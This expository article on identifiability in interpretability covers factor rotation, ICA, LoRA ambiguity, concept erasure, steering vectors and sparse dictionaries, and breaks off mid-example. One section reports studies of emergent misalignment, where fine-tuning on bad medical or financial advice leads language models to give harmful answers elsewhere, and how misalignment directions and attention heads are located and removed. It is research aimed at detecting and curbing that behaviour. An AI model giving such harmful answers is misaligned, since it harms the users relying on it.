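# When the location of a capability inside a neural network can be identified

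## What it means to identify where a capability is

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed when people use the network afterwards. To turn an input into an output, the network computes other numbers, called activations, which depend on the input. It does this in stages, called layers. The first layer turns the input into a list of activations, the next turns that list into another, and so on until the last layer produces the output. Each entry in these lists is called a hidden unit, or neuron.

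Most large language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a list of activations for each token. Each layer has two parts, a set of attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The attention heads move information between tokens. Each head computes how relevant each earlier token is to the current one, then copies a weighted mixture of the earlier tokens' activations to the current token. The MLP then transforms each token's activations separately. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use as a standard test case, has 144 attention heads in 12 layers.

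Researchers often report that a fact, skill or concept is located in a part of a network, such as one layer, a few attention heads or a direction in activation space. Methods for correcting a factual error or removing dangerous knowledge then act on that part. A localization claim states that a capability depends on a particular part of a network, that the part represents the capability, or that changing the part changes the capability. Such a claim can be wrong even when every measurement behind it is accurate, because the same measurements may fit several locations equally well.

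A capability here means a network's average score on a distribution of inputs. "Knowing capital cities" might mean the share of correct answers to questions of the form "What is the capital of Peru?" If f is the network, D the distribution of questions and s the scoring rule, the capability is the average of s(f(x)) over questions x from D. Because D is part of the definition, adding paraphrases, or the same questions in Spanish, defines a different capability. An attention head that mattered a great deal for the first capability may matter less for the second.

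### Identifiability and equivalence classes

Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, call a model identifiable when different parameter values always produce different distributions of the data. A model of an ordinary biased coin is identifiable, since enough tosses reveal the probability of heads. In their counterexample, a computer simulates a coin by drawing a number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and shows heads if the number is positive. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so no number of tosses can distinguish μ = 1, σ = 2 from μ = 2, σ = 4.

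The strict definition is too demanding for most practical work, so statisticians usually relax it to identifiability up to an equivalence class. The same can be done for locations. Let L be a candidate answer to "where is the capability?", and let E(L) be all the results that the permitted experiments would give if L were correct. The equivalence class of L is the set of all answers that share those results. The location is identifiable when E(L₁) = E(L₂) implies that L₁ and L₂ differ only in ways that don't matter to the claim. A localization claim is well-posed when it states its target, evidence and assumptions, and when the remaining equivalence class contains only one answer, apart from differences that don't matter to the claim. A wider range of experiments can shrink the class. An assumption that rules out some candidates can also shrink it, but the result then depends on that assumption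 being true.

Some ambiguity about where a capability is located is harmless, because the weights can change in ways that nobody would say had moved the capability. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys changes to the weights that leave a network's function exactly as it was. Swapping two hidden units together with their connections changes only their order. Flipping the sign of both the incoming and outgoing weights also preserves the function for some kinds of unit, as does doubling the incoming weights and halving the outgoing ones for others.

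Attention heads allow a larger change of this kind. A head computes relevance from two weight matrices, W_Q and W_K, which enter only through the product W_Q W_Kᵀ. For any invertible matrix g, replacing W_Q by W_Q g⁻¹ and W_K by W_K gᵀ leaves the product unchanged but may change what every coordinate inside the head means. This undermines a claim about the head's third coordinate but doesn't affect one about the whole head. Whether an ambiguity is serious therefore depends on the size of the parts the claim names. It is always serious when the equivalence class includes different parts of the network at that size, or different mixtures of the things the claim is meant to distinguish, as with the rotated factors of factor analysis.

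### Two units that hold the same value

A very small network is enough to show the serious kind. Suppose that two hidden units compute the same value h from the input, and that the output is

output = a·h + b·h, with a + b = 1.

When two units each hold h exactly and the output is their sum weighted by a and b, the output equals h whenever a + b = 1. This is true if a = 1 and b = 0, if a = b = ½, or if a = 3 and b = −2. Experiments on inputs and outputs can determine only the sum of the weights. An investigator can find a and b individually by looking inside the network, but "where is h?" still has two answers because both units hold it.

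*Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) works out the general version for networks with one hidden layer and a common S-shaped activation function. Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that if no unit is redundant, the function such a network computes determines all its weights, up to the order and sign of the units. If some units are duplicates, the function determines only the sum of their outgoing weights, and the equivalent networks form a connected continuum. Exact duplicates are vanishingly rare among all possible settings of the weights, but Farrugia-Roberts points out that training does not choose settings at random and may favour simple functions that need fewer units than the network has.

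The split between a and b depends on their starting values. Suppose training begins at a = 0.5 and b = −0.5, so that the two units cancel and the output is zero, and gradient descent (the usual training method, which changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the error) adjusts only these two weights. The error depends on a and b only through their sum, so both weights receive the same correction at every step and the difference between them stays at 1. Training ends at a = 1, b = 0. A different starting difference would have given a different split but the same behaviour.

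An extra assumption can pick out one member of the class. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) study one-hidden-layer networks and prove that a broad family of function-preserving changes acts on the hidden activations in just three ways, by adding features, duplicating them or rescaling them. For a small logic task, they show networks that compute exactly the same function but whose patterns of similarity between internal responses to different inputs are nearly uncorrelated. They also give conditions under which the similarity pattern is unique if the network is assumed to have the smallest overall weights among its equivalents. In the two-unit example, minimising a² + b² gives the single answer a = b = ½, but those are not the values in the network that gradient descent produced.

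Larger trained networks vary in the same way. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 recurrent networks (networks that process a sequence one step at a time) to track whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. The researchers then copied the activations of chosen hidden units from one sequence into another and checked whether the output followed the copied value. The smallest set of units for which it did so more than 90% of the time had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one, so perfect accuracy did not determine even the number of units needed.

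He and colleagues also prove when experiments can settle a claim about mechanism. They define D* as the average information one trial provides for distinguishing the real network from the nearest network in which the claim is false. If D* is zero, no number of trials will establish the claim. Otherwise, an experimenter who accepts an error probability α needs at least log(1/α)/D* trials on average. Whether D* is zero depends on which parts of the network the experimenter can access. One of their cases compares a looped network of four noisy units with a chain without loops that responds identically to every input at a chosen delay. D* is exactly zero for behavioural tests at that delay, but recording a single interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

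### Four questions in one

The question "Where is the capability?" combines at least four questions, which have different answers for the two-unit network trained to a = 1 and b = 0.

| Question | Test | Answer in the two-unit network |
|---|---|---|
| Where can an observer read the information out? | Predict h from the activation of one unit | Either unit |
| Where does intervening change the behaviour? | Set the activation of one unit to zero | Unit 1 only |
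| Where can a weight edit change the behaviour? | Alter one outgoing weight until the output is zero | Either: set a to 0, or b to −1 |
| Where did training write it? | Compare the weights before and after training | Both: each outgoing weight rose by 0.5 |

To find where information can be decoded in a model, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from the activations. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper about causal inference in interpretability research, uses refusal as its example. If a probe on some layer predicts whether a chatbot will refuse a request, refusal is decodable at that layer. This does not show that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer may cause both the decodable signal and the refusal.

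An intervention gives stronger evidence. If replacing the activations at that layer makes the model refuse, the layer affects refusal under the tested conditions. Other routes through the network may affect refusal equally well, and the experiment does not show whether the model could refuse without this one. Joshi and colleagues require further evidence that alternatives fail before calling something "the mechanism" rather than "a mechanism".

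A successful weight edit is evidence that the behaviour can be changed where the edit was made. In the small network, setting b to −1 removes the output, even though unit 2 contributed nothing before the edit and both units still compute h afterwards. To show that the edited place is special, an experimenter also has to try edits of the same size elsewhere.

The last question, where training stored the capability, is usually the hardest to answer. In ordinary training, nearly every example changes nearly all the weights, so comparing the weights before and after training doesn't separate the changes that store one fact from those that store everything else the model learned. The weights that training changed to store a piece of knowledge, called the storage site, are known only when the experimenter chose them, for instance by freezing the rest of the network.

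### Agreement between runs

Many localization methods involve their own training, and a common check is to run the method twice on the same data with different random seeds and compare the parts it identifies. If both runs have recovered the true structure, their results must agree up to order, sign and scale, so disagreement means that at least one run has failed. The cause may be that the problem has no unique answer, or only that there was too little data or the search was unfinished.

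Agreement is not sufficient, because a method can return the same wrong answer every time. Someone who locates h by picking the unit with the largest outgoing weight will pick unit 1 on every run, although unit 2 holds h just as exactly. Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that identifiability is a property of the model, not of any particular estimation method. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with an autoencoder, a network that compresses data into a code and then reconstructs the data from the code. Applying any invertible remixing to the code and undoing it before reconstruction leaves the result exactly as good, so one solution might keep speech and music in separate coordinates while another blends them. Reconstruction error cannot distinguish the two solutions, but a training procedure that consistently reached the blended one would produce excellent agreement.

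Comparing two separately trained networks is a different test. The parity networks of He and colleagues differ internally, so a method that identified different parts in each network could be correct for all of them.

### What a complete claim states

Two papers from 2026 ask researchers to state their assumptions in writing. Joshi and colleagues want each claim to name the quantity it targets, the interventions it relies on and the equivalence class of explanations that the evidence leaves open. They examined 185 claims from 50 papers and found that 53.5% could be read as making a stronger causal claim than the method supports. In a typical case, researchers find one sufficient set of components and call it "the circuit". The exact percentage deserves little weight, because a language model made the original annotations and seven models that repeated the exercise produced figures from 34%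 to 66%. Joshi and colleagues add that the percentage measures wording and that the findings themselves may be sound.

Lin and Liu (2026) audited ten interpretability papers and found none with a section on identifying assumptions, though six discussed such assumptions in part. Five supported a causal claim with a validation score, such as the effect of an ablation (removing a component or replacing it with a neutral value), without stating what would make that score decisive. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, and one person coded them. An extension to 30 papers also found no dedicated sections, but this adds little because the coders read only titles and abstracts, which would not be expected to show such a section. The argument does not depend on these counts. Lin and Liu write that "Validation is not identification", because a proposed mechanism can pass every test while rival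 mechanisms would pass the same tests. They would require authors to declare whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that identifies it, list the assumptions, provide a test or possible refutation for each core assumption, and explain what changes if one fails.

One objection is that none of this matters as long as the intervention works. Neel Nanda and co-authors argued in 2025 for judging interpretability by its results on well-chosen practical tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on such a task carries over to new conditions only if it rules out internal explanations that would pass the task but fail elsewhere. Each position is reasonable for some purposes. Setting b to −1 is enough for someone who needs the two-unit network to output zero today, but not for someone who needs h removed from the network.

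For localization, a complete claim has five ingredients:

- the target, meaning the score and the distribution of inputs that define the capability;
- the units among which the search takes place, such as neurons, heads, layers or directions;
- the intervention class, meaning the changes that the experimenter may make and, for claims about readout or training, the measurements that take their place;
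- the budget, meaning how many units the answer may include and how strong an effect must be to count;
- the equivalence class, meaning the other answers that would have passed the same tests.

Work by He and colleagues on GPT-2 small and five models of the same design, which differ from one another only in random seed, comes close to this standard. The target task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. The units are the 144 attention heads, the intervention copies head activations from one prompt into another, and the budget is two heads at a stated success rate. In each of the five models, exactly one pair of heads suffices, so the question has one answer. In GPT-2 small, the smallest sufficient set has three heads, which exceeds the budget. The answer also depends on the required success rate. At 95%, some of the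 five models need three heads while others still need two.

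## Low-rank factors and the rotation problem

A network's design determines which weights belong to each attention head, so a search over heads starts from a fixed list of candidates, but a search over directions in activation space has no such list because any mixture of two directions is another direction. Psychologists faced this problem in the first half of the twentieth century, when they tried to explain people's scores on many tests by a few underlying abilities.

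### The factor model

Their method, factor analysis, assumes that

x = Λf + ε.

Here x is the list of a person's test scores, f is a shorter list of unobserved abilities, called factors, and ε is noise that affects each test separately. The matrix Λ contains the loadings, which measure how strongly each test depends on each factor. By convention the factors are uncorrelated and have variance 1. If Ψ is the covariance matrix of the noise, the covariance matrix of the scores is ΛΛᵀ + Ψ.

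Now let R be any orthogonal matrix, meaning a rotation or reflection, so that RRᵀ is the identity. Replace the loadings by ΛR and the factors by Rᵀf. The new factors are still uncorrelated with variance 1, and the covariance of the scores is

(ΛR)(ΛR)ᵀ + Ψ = ΛRRᵀΛᵀ + Ψ = ΛΛᵀ + Ψ,

exactly as before. If the factors and the noise are Gaussian (normally distributed), the means and covariances determine the entire distribution of the scores. No amount of data can then separate Λ from ΛR. Hyvärinen and colleagues also explain this by counting. The covariance matrix of n variables has only about n²/2 different entries, too few to determine the n² entries of a square matrix of loadings.

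Four tests and two factors are enough for an example:

| Test | Loadings | Loadings after a 45-degree turn |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Reading | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Algebra | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| Geometry | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |

In the first column of loadings, one ability affects only the two language tests and the other affects only the two mathematics tests. In the second column, every test depends equally strongly on both abilities. Apart from noise, the covariance of two tests is the dot product of their loadings. For vocabulary and reading, the covariance is 1 in both columns. For vocabulary and algebra, it is 0 in the first column and −0.5 + 0.5 = 0 in the second. Every other pair also has the same covariance in both columns.

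If the four tests were neurons and the factors were concepts, one researcher could report that each concept has its own pair of neurons, and another could report from the same data that both concepts are spread over all four. Once Ψ is known, the data determine the plane that the two columns of Λ span, so a claim about that plane can be well-posed even though a claim about either axis within it is not.

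### Simple structure and varimax

Louis Thurstone, who developed factor analysis with several factors in the 1930s and 1940s, proposed choosing the rotation that gives the most zero loadings. He called the result simple structure. In 1958 Henry Kaiser turned the idea into a formula called varimax. It selects the rotation that maximises the variance of the squared loadings within each column, summed over the columns. For the localized loadings above, the squared loadings in each column are two ones and two zeros, with variance 0.25, so the total is 0.5. After the 45-degree turn, every squared loading is 0.5, so the total is zero.

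Varimax therefore returns the localized loadings, but it would also return them if the mixed loadings had produced the scores, because its input would be the same. With Gaussian data, a preference for simple structure only determines how we describe the plane and provides no evidence about which abilities exist.

Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, argue that statisticians drew too broad a conclusion from the Gaussian case. Their argument uses kurtosis, the average fourth power of a variable's deviation from its mean, divided by the square of its variance. A Gaussian variable has kurtosis 3, and variables with heavier tails usually have more. Rohe and Zeng prove that if the factors are independent and each has kurtosis above 3, varimax recovers them from unlimited data, up to order and sign. A factor that is exactly zero more than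 five-sixths of the time always meets the kurtosis condition. Thurstone's search for zeros can therefore count as evidence if the factors are independent.

Thurstone's visual check fits this account. He plotted pairs of factors against each other and looked for points concentrated along two "radial streaks". He wrote that a round cloud "leaves one unconvinced, no matter where the axes are drawn". Rohe and Zeng found such streaks in a table of 300,000 *New York Times* articles and the words they contain, and varimax rotated the axes to line up with the streaks.

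The evidence becomes weak when the factors are nearly Gaussian. *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"* (2022) gives a sample size sufficient for recovery. One of its terms grows with the inverse square of the excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3), so cutting the excess to a tenth multiplies that term by a hundred. The bound may overstate the sample size needed, but it illustrates how a rotation can be identifiable in principle even when the available data are not enough to recover it.

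### Independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA) also relies on non-Gaussian data but does not require heavy tails. It assumes x = As, where the sources s are independent and A is an invertible mixing matrix. If at most one source is Gaussian, A is identifiable up to the order, sign and scale of the sources. The standard reference for this result is Pierre Comon's 1994 paper.

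Take two independent sources, each uniformly distributed with variance 1. A scatter plot of them fills a square. Every direction through the square has variance 1, and any two perpendicular directions are uncorrelated, so covariances contain no information about the axes. Kurtosis does. The excess kurtosis along a direction at angle θ to the first axis is

−1.2 (cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ).

The excess kurtosis is −1.2 along either true axis and −0.6 at 45 degrees. Adding independent variables generally brings the result closer to a Gaussian, so the directions farthest from Gaussian are those of the original sources.

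Varimax would give the wrong answer here. It maximises fourth powers, which works for heavy-tailed factors. Uniform sources have light tails, so their fourth powers are largest when the axes are rotated by 45 degrees. With enough data, varimax would therefore return the fully mixed axes on every run, and high agreement between runs would show only that the method made the same wrong assumption each time.

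Hyvärinen and colleagues give a short proof of the identifiability result. Suppose s and x = As each have independent entries, standardised so that A must be orthogonal. Because the entries of x are independent, the logarithm of their joint density is a sum of functions of one variable each, so its matrix of second derivatives is diagonal. That matrix also equals ADAᵀ, where the diagonal matrix D holds the second derivatives of the sources' log-densities. For non-Gaussian sources, the entries of D are all different at some point. A symmetric matrix with distinct eigenvalues has only one set of eigenvectors, up to order and sign, so A can only reorder the sources and flip their signs. A Gaussian log-density has the same second derivative everywhere, so if every source is Gaussian, D is a multiple of the identity and ADAᵀ is diagonal for any orthogonal A. The result still holds with one Gaussian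 source because the other entries of D can differ from its constant value.

Xi and Bloem-Reddy (2023), in *Indeterminacy in Generative Models*, prove a general rule that covers both methods. A transformation of the hidden variables is undetectable when the allowed mixing functions can absorb it and it turns one allowed source distribution into another. Factor analysis allows linear mixing and a single source distribution, the standard Gaussian, which rotations preserve but rescaling does not. ICA also allows linear mixing but accepts any independent non-Gaussian sources, and only reordering and rescaling turn one such set into another. Xi and Bloem-Reddy add that the ambiguity does not affect a task whose result is the same for every member of the equivalence class. Removing the whole plane in the four-test example is such a task, but removing "the first factor" is not.

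ICA's assumptions are hard to satisfy in a language model. Concepts in text are rarely independent, since a passage about Paris is more likely to mention France. A model may also represent more concepts than it has dimensions, which calls for an overcomplete dictionary like those learned by sparse autoencoders. If the model combines concepts nonlinearly, as it may, independence is no longer enough to identify them.

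### Low-rank updates and attention products

A similar ambiguity affects weights, even when a researcher can read every one of them. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune large models, leaves a weight matrix W frozen and trains an addition to it, BA. If W has thousands of rows and columns, B might have only eight columns and A only eight rows, so the update acts through eight directions at most. For any invertible matrix G of matching size,

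BA = (BG⁻¹)(GA).

The update determines its column space, the set of directions in which it can change the layer's output, and its row space, the set of input directions to which it responds. It does not determine a division of the update into separate parts.

For example, a rank-two update can be written as b₁a₁ᵀ + b₂a₂ᵀ. Each part measures how well the input matches one direction a and adds a corresponding amount of b to the output. Someone might say that the first part stores a medical fact and the second a financial one. But the same matrix is also

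b₁(a₁ + a₂)ᵀ + (b₂ − b₁)a₂ᵀ,

because the extra terms cancel. Deleting the first part leaves b₂a₂ᵀ under one description and (b₂ − b₁)a₂ᵀ under the other. These are different networks, so "the effect of ablating the first part" has no single value until someone chooses a factorization.

Training produces particular matrices B and A, but their division into parts depends heavily on the random values they started from. This is because, under gradient descent with very small steps, the matrix BᵀB − AAᵀ keeps its initial value throughout training, much as the difference a − b did in the two-unit network.

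The query-key product W_Q W_Kᵀ in an attention head has the same freedom. In GPT-2 small, each of a head's 64 internal coordinates contributes one rank-one matrix to the product, and only the sum of these matrices affects the head's behaviour. Many newer models have less freedom because they encode a token's position by rotating its query and key vectors, two coordinates at a time and at a different rate for each pair. Only rotations and rescalings within a pair are compatible with this encoding, so the pairs are meaningful units, but the individual coordinates are not.

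Researchers often use singular value decomposition to choose one set of parts. It writes a matrix as a sum of terms σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, where the uᵢ are perpendicular unit vectors, as are the vᵢ, and the σᵢ are nonnegative strengths called singular values. If the nonzero singular values are all different, the terms are unique. If two are equal, their directions can rotate together without changing the matrix. If two are nearly equal, a small change to the matrix can rotate their directions a lot. For a tiny ε, the matrix with diagonal entries 1 + ε and 1 and zeros elsewhere is almost identical to the matrix with ones on the diagonal and ε elsewhere. But the first has singular directions along the coordinate axes, and the second has them at 45 degrees to the axes.

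Uniqueness also depends on the convention that the directions are perpendicular, which a trained network need not follow. Suppose that training stored two facts as b₁a₁ᵀ + b₂a₂ᵀ, with all four vectors of length 1, a₁ and a₂ perpendicular, and b₁ and b₂ at an angle of 60 degrees. The singular values, 1.22 and 0.71, are different, so the decomposition is unique. But its input directions are (a₁ + a₂)/√2 and (a₁ − a₂)/√2, each of which mixes the two facts equally. Methods that split weights into sums of rank-one components have to replace the perpendicularity convention with some other assumption.

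### What a nonlinearity fixes

Each hidden unit in an MLP applies a nonlinear function to its own input, between the two weight matrices. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Reordering ReLU units doesn't change the MLP's output, and neither does multiplying a unit's incoming weights and any bias by a positive number c while dividing its outgoing weights by c, since ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z).

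Rotating the units, by contrast, can change the output. Applied to the pair (1, −1), ReLU gives (1, 0). Rotating the pair by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). A nonlinearity that acts on each unit separately therefore excludes most mixtures of units, as non-Gaussian sources exclude most rotations in ICA. This makes it meaningful to refer to a particular hidden unit, which is often not true of a particular coordinate of a query vector.

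This does not imply that each unit represents one concept. The scaling freedom also makes some rankings of units unreliable. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten can move it to the top of a ranking by incoming weight size without affecting any output. The product of the incoming and outgoing sizes does not change, so it is a safer basis for comparison.

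### Task subspaces

Claims about a subspace avoid the rotation problem if the evidence determines the subspace itself. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, study how a model infers a task from examples in its prompt. They model the tasks as linear regression, where the correct answer to input x in task t is wᵀx plus noise, with w = Uβₜ. The columns of U are a few perpendicular directions that all the tasks share, and βₜ specifies the task.

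If C is the covariance matrix of the inputs and y is the answer, the average of xy within task t is CUβₜ. With C known and enough different tasks, these averages determine the subspace that U spans. They do not determine U itself, because UR with coordinates Rᵀβₜ makes the same predictions. The calculation also requires knowing which examples belong to which task. If β averages to zero across tasks, the average of xy over all the examples is zero, so it cannot identify the subspace however many unlabelled examples are added.

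Tang and colleagues then looked for such a subspace in the language model Llama-3-8B. They took prompts that gave examples of factual relations and made corrupted versions that mixed up the relation, which made the model less accurate. They then copied part of the activations from an intact prompt into a corrupted one. Copying a subspace of 68 to 73 dimensions, out of 4,096, restored 78.8% of the lost accuracy, while copying everything except that subspace restored none. Random subspaces of the same size had little effect, and inserting the subspace activations from a different relation moved the answers towards that relation.

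The complement's failure matters because a successful transplant alone would leave open whether the rest of the activations could do the same job. But the experiment determines the subspace less exactly than the theorem does, because adding a few irrelevant dimensions or tilting the subspace slightly might give much the same result. The theorem concerns linear regression and doesn't guarantee that a transformer has a single subspace to find. Tang and colleagues claim only that a compact subspace carries much of the recoverable information, not that they have found the full circuit.

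### Erasing a concept

Concept erasure changes a network's activations so that a chosen concept, such as gender, can no longer be predicted from them. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) studies erasers that replace the activations x with r(x) = Px + b. It proves that no linear classifier can predict the concept z after erasure if and only if PΣ = 0, where Σ is the matrix of covariances between the activations and the concept. This condition is "far from identifying unique values" of P and b, since even P = 0 satisfies it, by deleting all the information in the activations.

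They obtain a unique eraser by adding a criterion. Among all erasers that satisfy the condition, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) is the one that changes the activations least, measured by average squared distance. A two-dimensional example makes the choice visible. Let n and z be uncorrelated, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the activations be

x₁ = n + z and x₂ = n.

Only x₁ covaries with z. The obvious eraser sets x₁ to zero and gives (0, n), with an average squared change of 2. LEACE replaces x₁ with x₂, which subtracts z and keeps the rest. This gives (n, n), with an average squared change of 1. Both outputs have zero covariance with z, so a test of linear predictability cannot distinguish them.

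The difference between the two erasers can disappear after retraining. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, prove that two projections that delete the same directions lead to identical predictions if someone then retrains a linear classifier without regularization (a penalty on large weights). In the example, a new classifier can recover n from either output. But a frozen network whose next layer reads only x₁ receives n from LEACE and zero from the simpler eraser. Holstege and colleagues propose a third eraser, SPLICE, which must also preserve the covariance between the activations and a task that the user wants to protect. SPLICE is also unique, but under this different criterion. An eraser's uniqueness therefore depends on how the user defines a good edit, and we cannot infer from it alone where the network keeps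 the concept.

Overlap between concepts makes the choice harder. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) considers two feature directions with cosine similarity ρ (the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular). Removing the second by perpendicular projection multiplies the squared length of the first by 1 − ρ², so only 19% remains at ρ = 0.9. A slanted projection can preserve the first feature exactly, but it must amplify some other direction by at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), or about 2.3 times at ρ = 0.9.

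The guarantee also applies only to linear readout at the place of the edit. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) used LEACE to erase a measure of an object's spatial extent from a network's activations. Within one attention sub-layer of the edit, a linear probe could predict the measure almost as well as if nothing had been erased, because the network still had information from which it could rebuild the linear signal. The erased direction was where a linear classifier could read the variable at that point, but it didn't contain all the network's information about the variable.

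### Steering vectors

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, for example to make its writing more formal. They usually compute it as the average difference in activations between formal and informal prompts. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that researchers cannot identify a unique steering vector from the model's behaviour.

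The argument uses the Jacobian J, a matrix of how much each output changes per small change in each activation. Adding αv to the activations, where v is a steering vector and α is small, changes the outputs by approximately αJv. If Jv₀ = 0 for some nonzero v₀, then v + v₀ has approximately the same effect as v. The same is true of v plus any multiple of v₀, so infinitely many steering vectors are approximately equivalent.

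J depends on the prompt, so two vectors that behave alike on every prompt must differ by a v₀ that has no effect on any of them. This requirement is stronger than it appears, because a direction with no effect on one prompt may have an effect on another. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate the number of ineffective directions from how little the activations vary along them, and acknowledge that they have not checked this against the Jacobian. Pushing activations along a direction could have a large effect even if they rarely vary along it.

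In the experiments they steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct towards five traits, including formality and truthfulness, and used automatic classifiers to score the text. Adding a random perpendicular vector to the steering vector changed the scores by an average of only 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. They also compared each steering vector with one found by principal component analysis. The two vectors often pointed in very different directions, with cosine similarities from −0.54 to 0.32, yet their scores differed by no more than about 0.25 standard deviations. This second result is hard to interpret, because the scores would also be similar if neither vector had much effect.

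The perpendicular vectors did, however, change the model's outputs substantially, in ways that the trait classifiers did not detect. Venkatesh and Kurapath measured these changes in more detail by comparing the logits, the scores that a model assigns to every possible next token. For formality in Qwen, steering moved the logits by a distance of 43.7, and adding a perpendicular vector of matched length moved them by another 40.9. For truthfulness, the second shift was larger than the first, at 118.2 against 113.1. The shifts were smaller than those between the steering vector and a random vector.

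So the experiments support a narrower conclusion than the theorem. Many directions are equivalent when judged by a formality score, but fewer are when judged by the full set of logits. Someone who only wants more formal text may be content with any of the directions that are equivalent by that score, but claiming that one of them *is* the model's representation of formality requires evidence that distinguishes it from the others.

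### Directions shared by misaligned models

Agreement between models is one kind of evidence. Fine-tuning on narrowly harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, can make a language model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. In 2025 Anna Soligo and co-authors reported that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets had similar misalignment directions, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. If every such model used the same direction, we would have a reason to treat that direction as the location of the behaviour.

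In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that the agreement depends on the format of the training data. In Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the directions from bad medical advice and risky financial advice had an average similarity of 0.77, while those from bad medical advice and insecure code had an average similarity of −0.04. In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, rewriting the medical dataset as code, with the same content, produced a direction whose similarity to the original was only 0.46.

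They also tested whether an intervention transfers between models. The Olmo model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction cut this to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction instead raised it to 15.28%. This result covers only one model at one layer, but it refutes the claim that any misaligned model's direction works on the others.

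A shared subspace could still exist, because two models can use perpendicular directions within the same plane. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) looked for one in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf ran the same responses through the model twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once as careful, and took the four main directions of difference in each of four subject areas, including code. On a scale where identical subspaces score 1, the subspaces for the four areas overlapped by 0.513 on average, compared with 0.0008 for random ones.

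Removing this subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size made no difference. Adding it to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. These results don't depend on a choice of axes, because projecting out a subspace has the same effect whichever directions describe it. But removing the subspace also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so the subspace may be necessary for learning anything from those examples rather than specifically for the spread of misalignment. Three attempts to remove the tendency by editing the weights after fine-tuning failed, so a later weight edit may not work even in a place where intervening during training does.

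Nadaf also found that separately fine-tuned models shared a direction with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 expected by chance. This is compatible with the findings of Li and colleagues, because the published misaligned models Nadaf used were all trained on medical, financial or sports advice, not code.

Models can also be compared by their attention heads, without choosing directions inside them. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on those three kinds of advice. In each model, they ranked 368 heads by how far each moved the activations towards that model's misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three models. Replacing each model's top five heads with their original versions reduced misaligned answers from 38.9% to 22.9% for medical advice, from 50.7% to 12.5% for finance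 and from 41.7% to 11.1% for sports. In each model, this reduced misaligned answers more than replacing any of ten random sets of heads from the same layers.

The shared heads were also partly interchangeable. When Haseeb and Tahir copied the heads' outputs from one fine-tuned model into another, the copies reproduced between 59% and 119% of the effect that the second model's own heads had on its preference for harmful responses. Both this test and the replacement test used only nine prompts, and most of the medical model's misalignment remained after the replacement. The comparison with random sets also does not rule out that some other well-chosen set of heads would work equally well. All three models started from the same weights, so each head had the same number and the same initial role in every model. Two models trained from scratch could hold identical heads in a different order, and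 matching them by number would find no agreement.

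## Sparse autoencoder features

When a language model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, ICA cannot separate them. If only a few of the concepts are relevant to any one piece of text, sparsity can take over the role that independence has in ICA. The model is

x = Dz.

Here x is a list of n activations, and D is a dictionary whose m columns are vectors of length 1. The code z has m coefficients, of which at most k are nonzero. Usually m is larger than n.

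### Unique codes for a known dictionary

The spark of D is the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted sum of them, with every weight nonzero, equals zero. If D is known and its spark is greater than 2k, every activation has at most one k-sparse code. Suppose z and z′ are k-sparse codes for the same activation, so that D(z − z′) = 0. The difference z − z′ has at most 2k nonzero entries. If any entries were nonzero, the corresponding columns would be a dependent set of at most 2k columns, contradicting the assumption about the spark, so z = z′. Conversely, if the spark is 2k or less, moving half the terms of a dependent sum to the other side of the equation gives two k-sparse codes for one activation.

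Three directions in the plane are enough for an example:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (1, 1)/√2.

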